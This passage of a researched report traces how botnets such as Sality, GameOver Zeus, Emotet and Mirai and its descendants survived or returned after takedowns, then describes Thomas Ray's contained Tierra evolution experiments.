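The number of infected machines fell 31 percent, from 200,407 in early June to 137,863 on 7 July, according to Justice Department figures in CRN's *DOJ*. At that rate, the number would halve about every eight weeks, compared with eighteen months for Conficker in the median country. This comparison somewhat overstates the operation's success, because one month of data may mostly reflect the owners who were easiest to reach. The starting figure is far below the estimate of 500,000 to 1 million, probably because it covers a shorter period.

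### Whether GameOver Zeus came back

On 10 July 2014, about six weeks after the operation began, the security company Malcovery found a new version of GameOver Zeus in spam emails. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that it shared roughly 90 percent of its code with the original, but it had no peer-to-peer network. Instead, infected machines looked for central servers at domain names that the malware calculated. According to *Bank-stealing malware returns after US crackdown* (2014), Malcovery took the new version as a sign that the criminals did not intend to give up.

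The new botnet was easier to study because it had returned to central servers. Another security company, Arbor Networks, sinkholed some of the domains and saw infections rise steadily until 25 July, according to Help Net Security's *New Gameover Zeus variant steadily rebuilds downed botnet*. Softpedia's *Gameover Zeus Botnet May See a Second Take Down* reports that Arbor counted almost 8,500 victims, followed by a drop four days later, and that a third company, Seculert, estimated almost 10,000. The higher figure is about 5 percent of the number of machines still infected with the original in early June.

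The operators had kept their code and their access to a spam network, but they had to infect new machines almost from scratch. According to Sophos, the defenders still controlled the old peer-to-peer network. In a later speech about a reward for Bogachev, a U.S. Justice Department official called GameOver Zeus "neutralized" but acknowledged that Bogachev was still at large.

### Sality before the takedown

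Sality began in 2003 as a virus that spread when people copied infected program files to other computers. Its peer-to-peer version appeared in early 2008 and replaced an earlier version that used central servers. The botnet mainly delivered other malicious programs, which the operator could change as new opportunities arose. These programs stole passwords, sent spam, relayed other people's traffic and flooded websites with requests.

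For about the last eight years, it mainly delivered a program that stole cryptocurrency. When a victim copied a wallet address, the program could replace it with the operator's address, diverting the payment. Martin reports CrowdStrike's estimate that this brought in at least $150,000, or about $19,000 a year. CrowdStrike considered that enough to support one criminal with very low costs, though the botnet may have had other income.

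CyberScoop's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* reports that CrowdStrike linked Sality to three attacks that flooded their targets with traffic. The company thought these attacks suggested that Sality's operators occasionally had personal or political aims as well as financial ones.

### The disruption of 31 August 2026

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reports that CrowdStrike, working with the FBI, Defense Department investigators and other partners, sinkholed the peer-to-peer network. Authorities also seized domains linked to Sality in the United States and took action against others in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, because machines cut off from the network could otherwise have used the domains to download new programs.

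CrowdStrike put false entries into the lists of well-connected machines that Sality used to pass information, which cut the infected machines off from one another and from the operator. CrowdStrike's Tillmann Werner called it the most complex botnet takeover the company had done. Werner had worked with Rossow on the 2013 study that found a partial weakness in Sality's peer lists.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, had supported efforts to find and take down parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017. The partners coordinated through weekly calls in the weeks before the final operation. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) repeats these details from Europol's statement and includes two of the figures that made Sality's size confusing.

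### A million, 11 million or 15,000

The largest published figure for Sality's size is more than 700 times the smallest, mostly because the figures measure different things. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026), the company's account of the operation, gives the smallest. An earlier estimate by Symantec took the number of machines that other peers could reach directly and multiplied it by ten.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
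|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 | Minimum number of infected machines, extrapolated from the reachable ones | Symantec |
| 1.0 million | Addresses that contacted the sensors in one day in November 2012 | Rossow and colleagues |
| Up to 1 million | Infected machines at the botnet's peak | Europol, in The Sofia Globe |
| More than 11 million | Different addresses linked to the botnet over its life | Europol, in The Sofia Globe |
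| More than 15,000 | Infected machines cut off in 2026 | CrowdStrike |

Symantec's multiplier was probably much too low. Rossow and colleagues got responses from about 9,000 reachable machines, close to the roughly 10,000 that Symantec's estimate implied, but their sensors logged about 110 times as many addresses.

Europol does not date the peak, but a peak of a million machines is compatible with the 2012 measurements. Under the correction from Böck and colleagues, the million addresses would represent about 500,000 machines if providers reassigned addresses daily and about 975,000 if they reassigned them monthly. If some machines shared an address, the true number would be higher.

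The figure of 11 million addresses is a poor guide to the number of machines. If 15,000 machines each got a new address every day, they would use about 11 million in two years, assuming no address was repeated. CyberScoop mistakenly reported the addresses as "more than 11 million devices". CircleID correctly describes both of Europol's figures as the botnet's historical reach, not the number of machines its operator controlled at the end.

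Even the final count may have changed. Smith wrote in *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* that CrowdStrike's account gave more than 33,000 machines when he checked it on 4 September. The count could have risen if some machines were switched off on the day of the operation and contacted the sinkhole later.

By either count, Sality had lost more than 90 percent of its machines since 2012. If the decline was steady, the botnet halved in size about every two to three and a half years, more slowly than Conficker did in the median country. Most of the decline therefore came before the takedown, as owners cleaned or replaced their computers faster than the virus infected new ones.

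### Why Sality lasted 23 years

Sality had no peer-to-peer network for its first five years, so the network can explain at most 18 of its 23 years. During those 18 years, the network probably did protect the operator's control. Europol's partners spent nine years removing parts of the infrastructure without bringing down the whole network, whereas losing a central server could have ended the operator's control much sooner. Werner's comment about complexity also supports this, although a security company has an interest in stressing how hard its work was.

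But GameOver Zeus also had a highly resilient design, plus a backup channel that Sality lacked, and defenders broke it in less than three years. Its victims lost at least $37 million a year on average, roughly 2,000 times CrowdStrike's estimate of what Sality's cryptocurrency theft earned. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first measures victims' losses and the second is a minimum for part of the operator's income. But the gap is so large that police probably did not give the two botnets equal priority. Sality may have survived partly because it was hard to break and not worth the effort.

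The operator's location explains less. CrowdStrike believes that the group behind Sality works from Bashkortostan, a region of Russia, and nobody has announced an arrest. Bogachev was also in Russia, according to the charges, and avoided arrest, but that did not save GameOver Zeus. A safe location left somebody free to keep running Sality, which cost so little that even a small income could make it worthwhile.

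The Sality botnet survived because infected machines were neglected. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026) argues that infections last for years when owners do not notice them or rarely think about the machines. Conficker and Slammer support this, since both outlasted any known attempt to control them. Sality was especially suited to neglected machines because it hid in ordinary program files. An owner who cleaned a computer and then restored an infected program from a backup could bring the virus back.

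Neglect and infected files could have kept copies of Sality alive for decades without an operator, as happened with Conficker. But the operator probably needed both a resilient network and a lack of sustained police attention to stay in control of them for so long. Two botnets are too few to say how much each contributed, although the history of GameOver Zeus suggests that the network design would not have been enough if Sality had stolen as much as GameOver Zeus did.

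### What the takedown left undone

Smith notes that malicious programs already on infected computers remain active, so the cryptocurrency program could presumably still divert payments to the operator without new commands. The virus can also keep spreading through infected files that people share.

Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to identify the infected machines and notify their owners. Judging by Conficker, the cleanup is unlikely to be quick, especially if providers decide that a botnet without an operator is no longer urgent. GameOver Zeus declined much faster in its first month, but its victims had a more obvious reason to act because it stole bank details.

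The authorities have not publicly identified Sality's operator, who remains free to build another botnet. CrowdStrike considers the existing one irrecoverable, while The Next Web warns that the takedown may not be permanent. Both could be right, since the people behind GameOver Zeus never regained their old network but were infecting new machines within weeks of the takedown. CrowdStrike's judgment also depends on what else Sality installed before it was taken down. In 2013 Rossow and colleagues warned that an operator might use programs already on the machines to reconnect them, so defenders need to check those programs as well as the botnet.

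## Emotet and Mirai: botnets that returned after arrests and takedowns

Police took over Emotet, a botnet of Windows computers, in January 2021, but it returned ten months later. Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and video recorders, continued without its makers because they had published its source code in 2016. Other people were still running its descendants a decade later.

### Emotet's business

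Emotet began in 2014 as a program that stole bank details. According to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), its operators then began infecting computers through email attachments and selling access to other criminals, who installed their own programs. The buyers included the groups behind TrickBot, which stole banking details, and Ryuk, which encrypted victims' files for ransom. Sophos listed seven data-stealing programs and three kinds of ransomware that routinely followed an Emotet infection.

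One infection could therefore be very expensive. In 2017 Emotet infected the network of a school district in North Carolina. The district couldn't use the network for about two weeks and lost more than $1.4 million.

Emotet was cheap to run. Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021), found that the group moved $10.5 million through a single cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure. Some of the $10.5 million may have gone to partners rather than profit, and the group may also have used other platforms. But if the figures are roughly right, losing every server would have cost the operators a small part of the money they handled.

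### The January 2021 takedown

Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, police from eight countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Ukraine, took control of them and redirected the infected machines to police servers. Eurojust called this a "unique and new approach", although the 2014 operation against GameOver Zeus had also redirected infected machines.

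Police also sent an update to the victims' computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, police outside the United States replaced the Emotet program on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected machines downloaded the file during an update that Emotet's operators had already scheduled, and it cut the machines off from the operators. Defenders could not do this to Conficker, which accepted only files signed with its creators' key.

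The police file removed Emotet but not other malicious programs that had arrived through it. It did so on 25 April 2021, after a three-month delay. German police said the delay gave them time to secure evidence and gave owners a chance to look for other infections.

The U.S. Department of Justice said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers. Investigators had identified them by internet address over nine and a half months, so the figure is closer to the total number of machines infected during that period than to the number the botnet's operators controlled in January. It also does not show how many machines received the police file.

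Ukrainian police raided a residence and identified two Ukrainians who had taken part in the Emotet scheme, according to OCCRP's *Europol* (2021). One participant in the takedown was confident that it would last. He said police had taken the operators' backups and it would be "very hard for them to recover", according to ASIS's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*. Schaffer was more cautious in a newsletter at the time, noting that many suspects lived in countries that would not help with arrests, such as Russia, and that hackers often recovered quickly.

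### How Emotet came back

In mid-November 2021, researchers saw TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet on computers that TrickBot already controlled. TrickBot's operators had earlier been Emotet's customers, using it to install TrickBot. TrickBot was still available because it had survived attempts by US Cyber Command and Microsoft to disable it in autumn 2020.

The takedown had partly worked, because the operators did not get their old machines back. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 machines in the new botnet, or about 8 percent of the earlier 1.6 million. The new count covered a shorter period, however.

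Emotet's return depended most on people who still had the code and knew how to run the business, and the raid in Ukraine evidently had not removed enough of them. TrickBot saved them time, but they could probably have managed without it, since the people behind GameOver Zeus had restarted with only a spam campaign. They also had a financial reason to return, because ransomware gangs still wanted a supplier of infected machines. The security company Advanced Intelligence believed that one gang, Conti, had persuaded Emotet's operators to come back.

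The second Emotet never became as important as the first. TrickBot's operators shut it down in February 2022, and Conti broke up that spring. In July, Microsoft began blocking macros in Office files from the internet. Emotet had relied on these small programs inside documents to infect computers. Its spam stopped that month, resumed briefly in November, and ended in spring 2023 after one more series of campaigns. The timing suggests that losing its allies and an easy way to infect computers did Emotet more lasting damage than the takedown, but nobody outside the group knows why it stopped. In 2024, European police were still asking the public about Emotet's alleged leader.

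### Mirai's growth

Mirai was much less persistent on an infected device than Emotet. It ran only in memory, so a restart removed it. It spread by trying common factory-set passwords on devices across the internet, and most owners had never changed theirs.

Restarting a device did not change its password, and experts cited by ePanorama (2016) warned that Mirai could reinfect it within minutes. If an owner restarted a camera once a week and Mirai reinfected it ten minutes later, the camera would be clean for 0.1 percent of the time. Restarts therefore did almost nothing to reduce the number of infected devices.

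*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) tracked Mirai for seven months by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses that its random searches were bound to reach. The researchers could tell these searches from other traffic by a distinctive mark. They saw searches from 55.4 million addresses in all. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, they estimated the botnet's size from the number of addresses searching at the start of each hour.

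Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues give an early doubling time of about 75 minutes, but that rate can have held for only part of this period, because the growth after the first ten minutes averaged one doubling about every eight hours. The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, jumped to 600,000 at the end of November and had fallen to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

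The fall was concentrated in a few internet providers. Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5 percent of its infected devices, and three providers accounted for about 30 percent of the total decrease. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that these companies acted against Mirai, which is plausible because so many owners were unlikely to have secured their home devices at the same time. Rival malware that scanned the internet differently may instead have taken over some devices, which would then no longer have been counted.

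### What the makers wanted

Mirai's makers were Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, three Americans aged 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017. According to Jha's federal plea agreement, they wanted to send enough traffic to knock offline the websites and servers of business competitors and of people they held grudges against. They also wanted to make money, partly by renting the botnet to others.

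The competitors mattered because Jha and White ran a company that sold protection against such attacks. Krebs on Security (2017) reported that the two would attack an organization and then either demand money to stop or offer it their company's services. They mainly attacked servers for online games, especially Minecraft. One attack, in September 2016, hit the Krebs on Security website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second. It was the largest attack that the company protecting the site had seen.

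A plea agreement is better evidence of motive than is available for most worms released between 1999 and 2004, though prosecutors and defendants negotiate its wording.

On 30 September 2016, days after the attack on Krebs, Jha posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum under the name Anna-senpai and announced his retirement. Dark Reading describes the release as an apparent attempt to create "plausible deniability", presumably because finding the code on Jha's computer would prove less once anyone could have it. Mirai's makers then tried to destroy the evidence connecting them to the code.

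Within about two months of giving away Mirai's code, Jha and Norman had come out of retirement and built a second botnet. They ran it from December 2016 to February 2017 on more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. They used it to generate fake clicks on advertisements, which brought in about 200 bitcoin, then worth more than $180,000.

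### What publication changed

Several rival Mirai botnets appeared within days of the release. Antonakakis and colleagues eventually identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. Bursztein, one of the researchers, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that some groups attacked the same targets and probably belonged to the same people, so there were probably fewer than 33 operators.

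The original botnet had lost its lead by mid-October. On 21 October, a newer one attacked Dyn, a company that translates website names into addresses, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach. The attacker was probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn. The FBI does not believe Mirai's makers were responsible, according to ITPro's *Mirai*.

New operators did not need to improve the code to succeed. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest by one measure, yet Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that its software had evolved. Another botnet, whose operators changed its software rapidly, ranked only 19th of the 33. Rival operators competed for the same devices and attacked one another's command servers, and each copy of Mirai tried to remove other malicious programs from the device it infected. This competition limited individual botnets but did not help the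 devices' owners, because the devices passed from one operator to another.

One of the few changes that mattered came in late November, when a variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers. This brought infections to their peak of 600,000 and knocked about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers offline. The variant's operator, Daniel Kaye, said at his trial in Germany that he had wanted to control the routers silently, not break them. He also admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack a competitor. He received a suspended sentence.

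Mirai's makers avoided prison as well. In September 2018 a judge gave each of them five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000 in restitution. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government’s Motion for Downward Departure Pursuant to U.S.S.G. § 5K1.1* (2018) estimates that they had already spent more than 1,000 hours helping the FBI. Their work included helping to sort the sinkhole records from the Kelihos takedown so that internet providers could notify victims.

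None of this affected the published code. Its makers could not recall it, just as a company cannot recall an AI model that people have already downloaded. By 2018 prosecutors had charged another young American with running Satori, a Mirai variant that had infected hundreds of thousands of routers.

### Mirai's descendants in 2025 and 2026

Aisuru emerged in late 2024 and was launching record attacks by mid-2025. In October 2025 its operators used it to start Kimwolf, the botnet of television boxes that XLab put at more than 1.8 million devices. Particle.news' *U.S., Canada and Germany Disrupt Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad Botnets* describes Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, as derived from Mirai.

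The original Mirai could not reach devices behind a home router's protection. Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxies, services that sell customers the use of other people's home internet connections. Software on a television box or phone relays the customer's traffic, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. Some of these services were badly configured, which let Kimwolf's operators reach other devices in the same home.

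The security company Synthient disclosed the weakness on 2 January 2026. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the disclosure slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but other botnets soon copied the method.

On 19 March 2026, US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to all four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reported that the botnets had infected more than three million devices, five times Mirai's peak in 2016. Some of the botnets' attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the traffic that had hit Krebs on Security. Krebs on Security reported that the prime suspects in the Kimwolf case were a 22-year-old Canadian and a 15-year-old in Germany. Like Mirai's makers, the operators sold access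 to their botnets, and some of the attackers demanded money from victims.

### The action against NetNut

Authorities and companies also acted against the proxy services. In January 2026, Google took legal action against IPIDEA, the network through which Kimwolf had grown. On 2 July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, one of IPIDEA's biggest competitors, and Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices.

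Attackers have used NetNut to infect devices with Mirai variants, though NetNut itself is not descended from Mirai. NetNut had at least two million devices, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026). In one week in June, Google saw 316 groups of attackers, including spies, using what it believed were NetNut connections.

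NetNut belongs to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on NASDAQ. Security companies linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of devices whose owners had given little or no consent. Before the FBI seized the platform, Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet and reserved the right to sue over reports that harmed its brand, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Afterwards it promised to cooperate with the authorities over "any misuse of its infrastructure", according to Poireault's *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (2026). Poireault also cites technical reviews that found no clear request for consent in the apps that carried the software.

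Google estimated that the action had cut the devices available to NetNut "by millions". It had put the whole network at two million devices or more, so this would mean most of NetNut was gone, unless the network was much larger than that minimum. Google did not expect the effect to be permanent. After the action against IPIDEA, IPIDEA had bought capacity from competitors and resold it, and NetNut had become more popular. A proxy service can therefore recover without infecting new devices, as long as another network has connections to sell.

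### The dispute over cleaning victims' machines remotely

Police who run a sinkhole only answer machines that contact them. Sending a file that changes what runs on a victim's computer goes further, and usually happens without the owner's knowledge or consent.

US practice has become more permissive. In 2011 a court let the FBI send a stop command to machines in the Coreflood botnet, but the FBI removed the program only where the owners agreed. A December 2016 rule change allowed one judge to authorize remote searches of infected computers in many districts at once. Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had opposed the change because it let the government hack victims' computers as well as suspects'. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete attackers' access tools from hundreds of mail servers without asking the owners first.

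The Emotet operation also raised the problem of acting across borders. Police in other countries put the file on servers in their jurisdiction, intending computers in the United States and elsewhere to download it. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the operation was limited to what Emotet's operators had installed and did not extend to the computer owners' information. That answers the privacy concern but leaves open who may authorize a change to a computer in another country.

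The main argument for remote cleanup is that asking owners to clean their own machines works badly. Conficker's infections took about eighteen months to halve even after its creators abandoned it, and every infected machine can harm people other than its owner. The main objections are that an untested change can break a machine, deleting a program can destroy evidence, and an owner may wrongly assume the computer is now safe. Police reduced these risks by using Emotet's own update system, waiting three months before removing it, and sharing victims' details with national response teams. With these precautions, the removal seems justified, although it would be easier to judge if police had published how many machines it cleaned and whether any failed.

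The same method would achieve little against Mirai. A restart already deletes it, so a lasting cleanup has to change the device's password or repair its software, which is more intrusive and more likely to go wrong. A faulty change could do the kind of damage that Kaye accidentally did to Deutsche Telekom's customers. In 2017 somebody went further and released BrickerBot, which permanently disabled insecure devices so that botnets could not use them.

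Deutsche Telekom repaired its routers quickly through its own automatic update system. It was much better placed to do this than the police because it knew the hardware and could already change the software. Many of the unbranded television boxes in Kimwolf and Popa have no company that can repair them this way, and some already contained proxy software when their owners bought them.

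## Tierra: self-replicating programs bred for research

Tierra was a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built around the start of 1990 to watch evolution happen. Its self-copying programs changed through random errors in the copies, whereas Mirai changed because other people rewrote its published code. The versions that copied themselves most successfully took over the memory. In Ray's first run, parasites appeared within minutes. He had designed Tierra so that the programs could not run outside it.

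### Core War

Programmers had already created games in which programs compete for memory. In 1961 three programmers at Bell Laboratories played one called Darwin. One of them was Robert Morris, whose son later released the Morris worm. Dewdney introduced a similar game, Core War, in *Scientific American* in May 1984. According to a passage quoted in *Core War*, the idea came from the embellished story in which copies of Creeper overran a company's computers.

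Dewdney's *Computer Recreations* column describes Core War, a game in which two players each write a program in a simple language called Redcode. Both programs go into a circular memory of several thousand locations, in which the last location adjoins the first. They take turns executing one instruction each, and a program wins by making the other stop, usually by overwriting part of it. Copying is a good defence, because a program with several copies can lose one and continue. *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* reports that the winner of the first tournament copied itself.

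Core War programs improve only when their authors rewrite them. A random change would almost always break one, because most Redcode instructions include exact numbers, such as the distance to another location in memory. The language has only about ten operations, but Ray calculated that with these numbers included, it has about 100 billion possible instructions.

### What Ray wanted to see

All known life probably descends from a single origin, so biologists cannot easily tell which of its features are universal and which are peculiar to Earth. Ray (1991) wanted a second example of evolution for comparison, and in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* he describes his aim as "to synthesize rather than simulate life". He skipped the origin of life by starting with a program that could already copy itself, and hoped for something like the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of many kinds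 of animals more than 500 million years ago.

In most earlier simulations of evolution, the programmer wrote a rule for scoring the candidates, and the simulator copied those with high scores. Ray wanted the programs to copy themselves, so that success would mean only leaving more copies. He expected such programs to find ways of exploiting one another that no programmer would have thought of.

Ray was an ecologist who had spent years studying rain forests in Costa Rica. His fellow ecologists were unimpressed by the idea, and when he raised it at a graduate seminar in Delaware, he was "virtually laughed out of the room", according to *Artificial life* (Levy, 1992).

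### How Tierra worked

Tierra was a program that imitated a computer nobody had built. Its memory, which Ray called the soup, usually held about 60,000 instructions. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes how a run began:

1. Ray put one hand-written program, the ancestor, into the empty memory. It was 80 instructions long and could do nothing except copy itself.
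2. The ancestor found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of that length and copied itself there, one instruction at a time.
3. It released the copy, which got its own simulated processor and started copying itself too.
4. Once programs filled 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began removing some to make room.

The ancestor took 839 processor steps to make its first copy and 813 to make each later one. Memory usually reached the 80 percent threshold after about 400,000 steps, when it held about 375 programs.

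Ray thought of memory as territory and of processor time as energy, because a program could do nothing without processor time. The simulator gave each program a short turn on the real processor, in rotation. A program could write only in its own blocks of memory, but it could read and even run other programs' code.

The reaper removed programs from the top of a queue, and new programs joined at the bottom. A program moved up a place when it made an error, so the reaper removed faulty programs early and most others when they were old.

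The simulator introduced mutations in several ways. It flipped a random bit in memory about once every 10,000 instructions it executed, so even a program that escaped the reaper would eventually break. It also flipped a bit once every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. At that rate, about 3 to 8 percent of the ancestor's copies contained a copying error. Instructions also occasionally gave a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

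To make the programs less fragile, Ray gave Tierra only 32 instructions, none of which contained a number. A program jumped to another piece of code by specifying a short pattern of ones and zeros, and the simulator searched for the nearest complementary pattern. Ray borrowed this idea from the way molecules with matching shapes bind to each other. The patterns took up 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions.

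### Parasites, resistant hosts and hyper-parasites

Ray first ran Tierra on the night of 3 January 1990, on a laptop in his bedroom. Researchers had warned him that getting programs to evolve would take years, so he had written the ancestor only to test the simulator, but he never had to write another program for it.

The main types that evolved under conditions favouring short programs were:

| Type | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
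|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copied itself without help |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself, and parasites could not keep using its code |
| New parasite | 51 | Could use the resistant host's code |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copied itself and also used parasites' processors |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Could copy itself only beside similar programs |
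| Cheater | 27 | Took over processors as they passed between social programs |

A parasite could arise from an error in a single bit. The ancestor's copying routine began with a marker, and one mutation made this marker identical to the one at the end of the program. When a program with this error measured itself, it stopped at the changed marker and calculated a length of 45 instructions. It therefore copied only those instructions, and its offspring had no copying routine.

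The offspring could still reproduce if a complete program was nearby. When it called the missing routine, the simulator searched for the matching pattern up to a few hundred instructions away and found it in the neighbour. The parasite then ran the neighbour's code on its own processor to copy itself. A parasite could be shorter than its host because it didn't need its own copying routine, and it reproduced faster because it had less to copy.

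Parasites competed with their hosts for memory but did not damage them. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had none within range. Their searches failed, the errors moved them up the reaper's queue, and their numbers fell until the hosts recovered. With mutation turned off, Ray saw the two populations rise and fall in cycles, as predators and prey do.

Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance. Levy explains that running a resistant host's code made a parasite lose the record of its own size and location, so it could not make another copy. The host avoided this by measuring itself again for each copy, which took extra processor time. The 45-instruction parasite persisted indefinitely with the ancestor but soon died out when Ray put it between two resistant hosts.

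A 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite in one place, where seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced one. Ray (1994) explains in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that parasites could defeat this kind of resistance by remeasuring themselves before each copy.

The hyper-parasites resisted parasites and also took over their processors. One that Ray examined differed from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. When a parasite ran this hyper-parasite's copying routine, the parasite's processor continued through the hyper-parasite's code instead of returning to the parasite's own. That code replaced the parasite's record of its size and location with the hyper-parasite's, so from then on the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

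Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction after about 550 million instructions, and Ray thought he would never see parasites again. But the hyper-parasites then evolved into shorter programs that relied on similar neighbours to pass processors back to them, which made them vulnerable to the cheaters. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions, or three and a half days at the speed of Ray's laptop.

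Parasites also seemed to increase diversity. Ray ran a community of hosts of 20 different lengths for 30 million instructions, and only 8 lengths survived. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's. Ecologists expect this pattern when a predator holds back the strongest competitor, but Ray describes only one such comparison.

### Survival without a goal

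Ray gave the ancestor only the ability to copy itself, and nobody wrote parasitism or resistance into these programs. Resistant programs became common because they left more copies when parasites were around. Their survival resulted from selection, not from a goal that any of them pursued. Morris, by contrast, wrote his one-in-seven rule because he had foreseen a particular defence.

Popular accounts can blur this difference. Levy writes that hyper-parasites checked themselves for parasites and then attacked, but Ray's description of the code includes no such check. A hyper-parasite ran the same steps whether or not a parasite was present, and those steps happened to redirect the parasite's processor.

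Ray controlled the conditions for survival. When he gave every program an equal turn, shorter programs had an advantage because they could finish a copy in fewer turns. In one such run, the programs shrank to 22 instructions and needed only 146 processor steps to copy themselves, while the ancestor needed 5.75 times as many. When Ray gave longer programs more time, they usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000.

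The programs became efficient fastest when mutations affected about one in four of them per generation. At higher mutation rates, errors accumulated faster than selection could remove them, and the whole population often died out.

### Why the programs could not run anywhere else

Ray's first plan was riskier. He intended to write the programs in a real computer's language and run them on an isolated machine labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. In late 1989, about a year after the Morris worm, he discussed the idea with Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, who studied artificial life at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

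Levy describes the danger that carelessness or sabotage could let the programs onto other computers. If they kept evolving there, attempts to remove them would favour the versions that were hardest to remove, much as insecticides favour resistant insects. Langton and Farmer suggested simulating an imaginary computer whose language would work on no other machine. Ray adopted the suggestion and later called this danger the most urgent reason for it.

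Ray gave two other reasons for using a simulated computer: it could move to new hardware when the old machine became obsolete, and he could design its language to tolerate mutation. He admitted that the second reason might remove the danger of escape, because programs in a real computer's language might hardly evolve at all. But escaped programs could still have done harm, since the Morris worm spread without evolving.

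Ray argues that Tierra programs are contained because a real computer treats them as data, like the text of a letter. A program copied to another machine would do nothing there without the simulator. This argument is sound, but data is harmless only if the software that handles it works correctly. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) compared Tierra to a mail program, which safely carries messages from unpredictable and sometimes malicious people. The comparison was unfortunate because the Morris worm had broken into computers through a flaw in a mail program.

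Tierra had bugs as well. In May 1996, a four-machine test with mutation turned on soon crashed because mutated programs had used new instructions that did not work properly. To escape, however, a program would have had to trigger exactly the right bug and also contain working code for the real computer, and random mutation was extremely unlikely to produce both. The containment was weaker against a person who studied the simulator and deliberately planted a program.

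Tierra also depended on people continuing to use it. Ray hoped to find useful programs in it, and planned to remove their ability to reproduce before translating them into ordinary computer languages.

### A digital reserve on volunteers' computers

In 1993 Ray joined ATR, a research laboratory in Japan, where he planned a much larger Tierra spread across thousands of volunteers' computers. He had found that on a single machine, a tiny, fast-copying program could beat anything more complicated. A network would offer more variety. Programs that could find idle machines would get more processor time, perhaps by moving around the world to stay where it was night, as Tomlinson had once imagined for ordinary computing jobs. According to Slack in *Virtual Evolution*, Ray estimated that a single computer big enough for the experiment would cost $300 million.

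He called the network a reserve, after the rain forest reserves he was trying to protect in Costa Rica. He hoped that complex programs would evolve there without direction, and that people would then find uses for some of them, as farmers had done with wild plants and animals. Companies could breed these programs and sell versions that did not reproduce.

The plan had several safeguards. The Tierra software did not copy itself or move between machines, so each owner had to install it. *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that the evolving programs could not read the disk or use any memory outside their allotted block. If a program specified a network address, the software substituted the closest address of a participating machine. Ray also planned to limit how much traffic each program could send. *Network Tierra* (Ray, 1998) adds that Tierra ran at low priority and stopped for ten minutes whenever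 somebody touched the keyboard or mouse.

Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. *A network experiment* (Ray, 1995) reports that Ray arranged a trial network for him to experiment with at a 1995 workshop, but that Shimomura chose not to use it there. The workshop participants agreed unanimously that escape was not a realistic risk. However, they were not a neutral group, since most of the people on Ray's list of participants had worked on Tierra or on Avida, a related system.

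### What happened on the network

The tests Ray reported used at most about 150 machines, at institutions in Japan, the United States, Belgium, Britain and Switzerland. He wrote a new ancestor with two kinds of "cell", which ran different sections of its code at the same time. One kind copied the program, while the other compared conditions on different machines and chose where to send the copy.

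In tests in June 1996, more than 90 percent of the programs that moved between machines were lost on the way, and the population soon evolved to stay put. Ray's team worked on the losses and also introduced what it called the apocalypse, which killed every program on a machine at random intervals. The programs spread from machine to machine because Ray had made moving a condition of their lineages' survival.

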